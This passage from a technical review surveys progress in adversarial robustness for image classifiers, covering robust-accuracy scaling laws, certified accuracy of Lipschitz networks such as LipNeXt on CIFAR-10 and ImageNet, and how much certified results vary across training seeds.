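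The predicted loss with the q = 1.76 generator is 0.61 at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times as many as their best network required. Unlimited further computation could lower this loss by only 0.05, whereas a perfect generator would lower it by 0.08 without any more computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, even with a perfect generator, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to their estimate for people. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024. Their scaling law is a curve fitted to experiments and extended many orders of magnitude beyond them, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness is proven.

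As computation increases, the best network size and the best number of training images grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, a researcher should use about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. By this rule, the earlier record holder was too large for its training set. Following the rule helped at the scale Bartoldson and colleagues could test. They spent the same computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%, with almost the same standard accuracy.

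Few later results are available to test the law, since Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The main one is a transformer by Wu and colleagues, which scored 1.3 points higher than the best WideResNet despite using a sixth as many distinct generated images and a slightly worse generator. The constants fitted to WideResNets therefore don't carry over to other designs.

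But part of the transformer's lead may come from using more computation. Judging by the training speeds that Wu and colleagues give, it needs roughly 70 billion operations to process an image, compared with 39 billion for WideResNet-70-16. The law predicts a small gain from that extra computation, and 75% is too far below 90% to test the ceiling.

### Certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm

Certified accuracy has followed a similar course. It is best documented for CIFAR-10 and ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, where many groups have tested networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant. This radius is small, since an adversary who can change every pixel value by 8/255 can make an ℓ2 change about 12 times as long. *LipNeXt* gives the following results, including those for its own network, also called LipNeXt.

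| Network | Year | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 2021 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 2022 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
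| LipNeXt with generated images | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

From 2021 to 2026, standard accuracy rose by 18 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by 20. Networks from the same period can still differ mainly in the balance between the two. CPL and AOL certify nearly the same share of images at 36/255, but CPL is 7 points more accurate on ordinary images, while AOL's certified accuracy is 16 points higher at 108/255.

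The network in the last row differs from the one above it in two ways: it was trained with generated images, and it has 512 million parameters instead of 256 million. At the smaller size, generated images alone raised standard accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. Enlarging the network without adding images raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign that the network was fitting its training images too closely.

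Much of the progress doesn't depend on any particular kind of layer. Researchers put Cayley layers, introduced in 2021, into a newer, larger network, trained it with generated images, and reached 77.7% certified accuracy. BRONet's layers reached 78.3% with the same kind of training data.

### How LipNeXt limits its Lipschitz constant

Layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can easily shrink the differences between inputs, and that shrinks the margins on which certificates depend. LipNeXt mostly uses operations that preserve distances:

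- Orthogonal matrices mix the values stored at each position in the image. These matrices rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would spoil this property, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by another very small rotation. It approximates that rotation to save time, and corrects the accumulated error once in every pass through the training set.
- Shifts move some of the values to neighbouring positions, so that the network can compare different parts of the image. Most networks use convolutions for this, which take weighted sums over neighbouring pixels. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, provided that the image wraps around at the edges.
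- The activation function replaces three quarters of the values with their absolute values and leaves the rest alone.
- The final pooling step squares each channel's values at all positions, adds up the squares and takes the square root. An ordinary average over n positions would have a Lipschitz constant of only 1/√n, so it would make the margins smaller.

Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% and standard accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

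LipNeXt's activation function, the absolute value, is piecewise linear. Leino attributed missed certificates near corners of the decision boundary to piecewise linearity and suggested smooth activation functions as a remedy. But LipNeXt's pooling step is curved, so the network as a whole isn't piecewise linear, and the limit Leino described doesn't apply to it directly.

Pooling can round off the kind of corner that he studied. In the earlier example, the input (0.8ε, 0.8ε) lies 1.13ε from a right-angled corner, but the function max(x₁, x₂) certifies only 0.8ε. If two positions hold max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), pooling gives

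√(max(0, x₁)² + max(0, x₂)²),

which equals 1.13ε at that input, the true distance.

LipNeXt's success is not evidence against Leino's advice, because its designers didn't test that advice. They compared only piecewise-linear activation functions, whose certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 ranged from 72.5% to 73.2%.

### ImageNet and the choice of radius

Earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly on ImageNet, and LipNeXt improves on them mainly at a much larger size. With 2 billion parameters and trained without generated images, it reaches 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had reached 49.3% and 37.6% without generated images, and 52.3% and 40.7% with them.

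Enlarging LipNeXt improves both standard and certified accuracy. Making its layers four times as wide multiplies the number of parameters by about 16. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, this raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

The choice of training radius still involves a tradeoff between standard accuracy and robustness. When trained for certificates at radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter network reached 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 16 points lower than that of the version trained for radius 36/255, which had the same design and used the same photographs.

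Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, explain how a similar choice works through the Lipschitz constant L. The certified ℓ2 radius is

margin/(√2 × L).

Rescaling a trained network's scores doesn't change its certificates. But choosing the Lipschitz constant L before training affects what the network learns, because the training loss depends on the absolute size of the margin.

Suppose a two-class network certifies an image at exactly 36/255. If L = 1, its margin is 0.2, which the usual formula converts into a confidence of 55%. If L = 32, its margin is 6.4 and its confidence is 99.8%. With L = 1, the loss on this image is still high, so training keeps widening the margin, even if the network then gets some difficult images wrong. With L = 32, the loss is almost zero, so training can focus on the images the network misclassifies. A low L therefore favours robustness and a high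 L favours accuracy. Chiron and colleagues set L automatically so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy, which selects one point on this trade-off but does not remove it.

All these certified networks remain well behind the others. The smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified more than twice as many ImageNet images at radius 1 as LipNeXt did, though its certificates are probabilistic and it benefited from more training data. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, while the transformer of Wu and colleagues classifies 86.1% correctly under attacks of size 0.5. Because these are different networks, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much of LipNeXt's robustness its certificate misses.

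### Certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm

Certifying robustness to small changes in every pixel reduces accuracy more. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 65.1% at 2/255, by AD-CERT, and 40.4% at 8/255, by SortNet. Wu and colleagues' transformer has a standard accuracy 41 percentage points higher than SortNet's, and an empirical robust accuracy of 75.0% at 8/255.

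Part of that difference comes from the networks' different sizes and training, not only from requiring a proof. When Melis and colleagues held the design fixed, the loss of standard accuracy at 8/255 was about half as large.

Progress at a radius of 8/255 has been slow. The 2020 certified network on RobustBench has 44.7% standard and 32.2% certified accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so the certifier underestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and the network itself is weak. SortNet, from 2022, improved standard and certified accuracy by 8 to 10 points and still leads the newer AD-CERT at this radius.

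### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% standard accuracy, then tried to certify the same 100 test images on each, with a limit of five minutes per image.

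| ℓ∞ radius | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Standard accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. Those gains ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

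The comparison overstates the problem for those papers. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, without controlling the margins, whereas most of the papers concern networks built or trained for certification. The radii were also those at which the results are most sensitive, with the average share certified falling by about 30 points for each additional 0.001 of radius. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a spread of only about 0.001, or one seventh, in the radius a network can withstand.

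Certified training may not remove variation between runs, so small gains need repeated runs to confirm them. BRONet's lead of 0.8 points over LiResNet at 36/255 could be due to chance, as could the differences in results between LipNeXt's activation functions. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise from 61.4% to 81.7% between 2021 and 2026, because several groups contributed to it and generated images improved results for every type of layer researchers tested.
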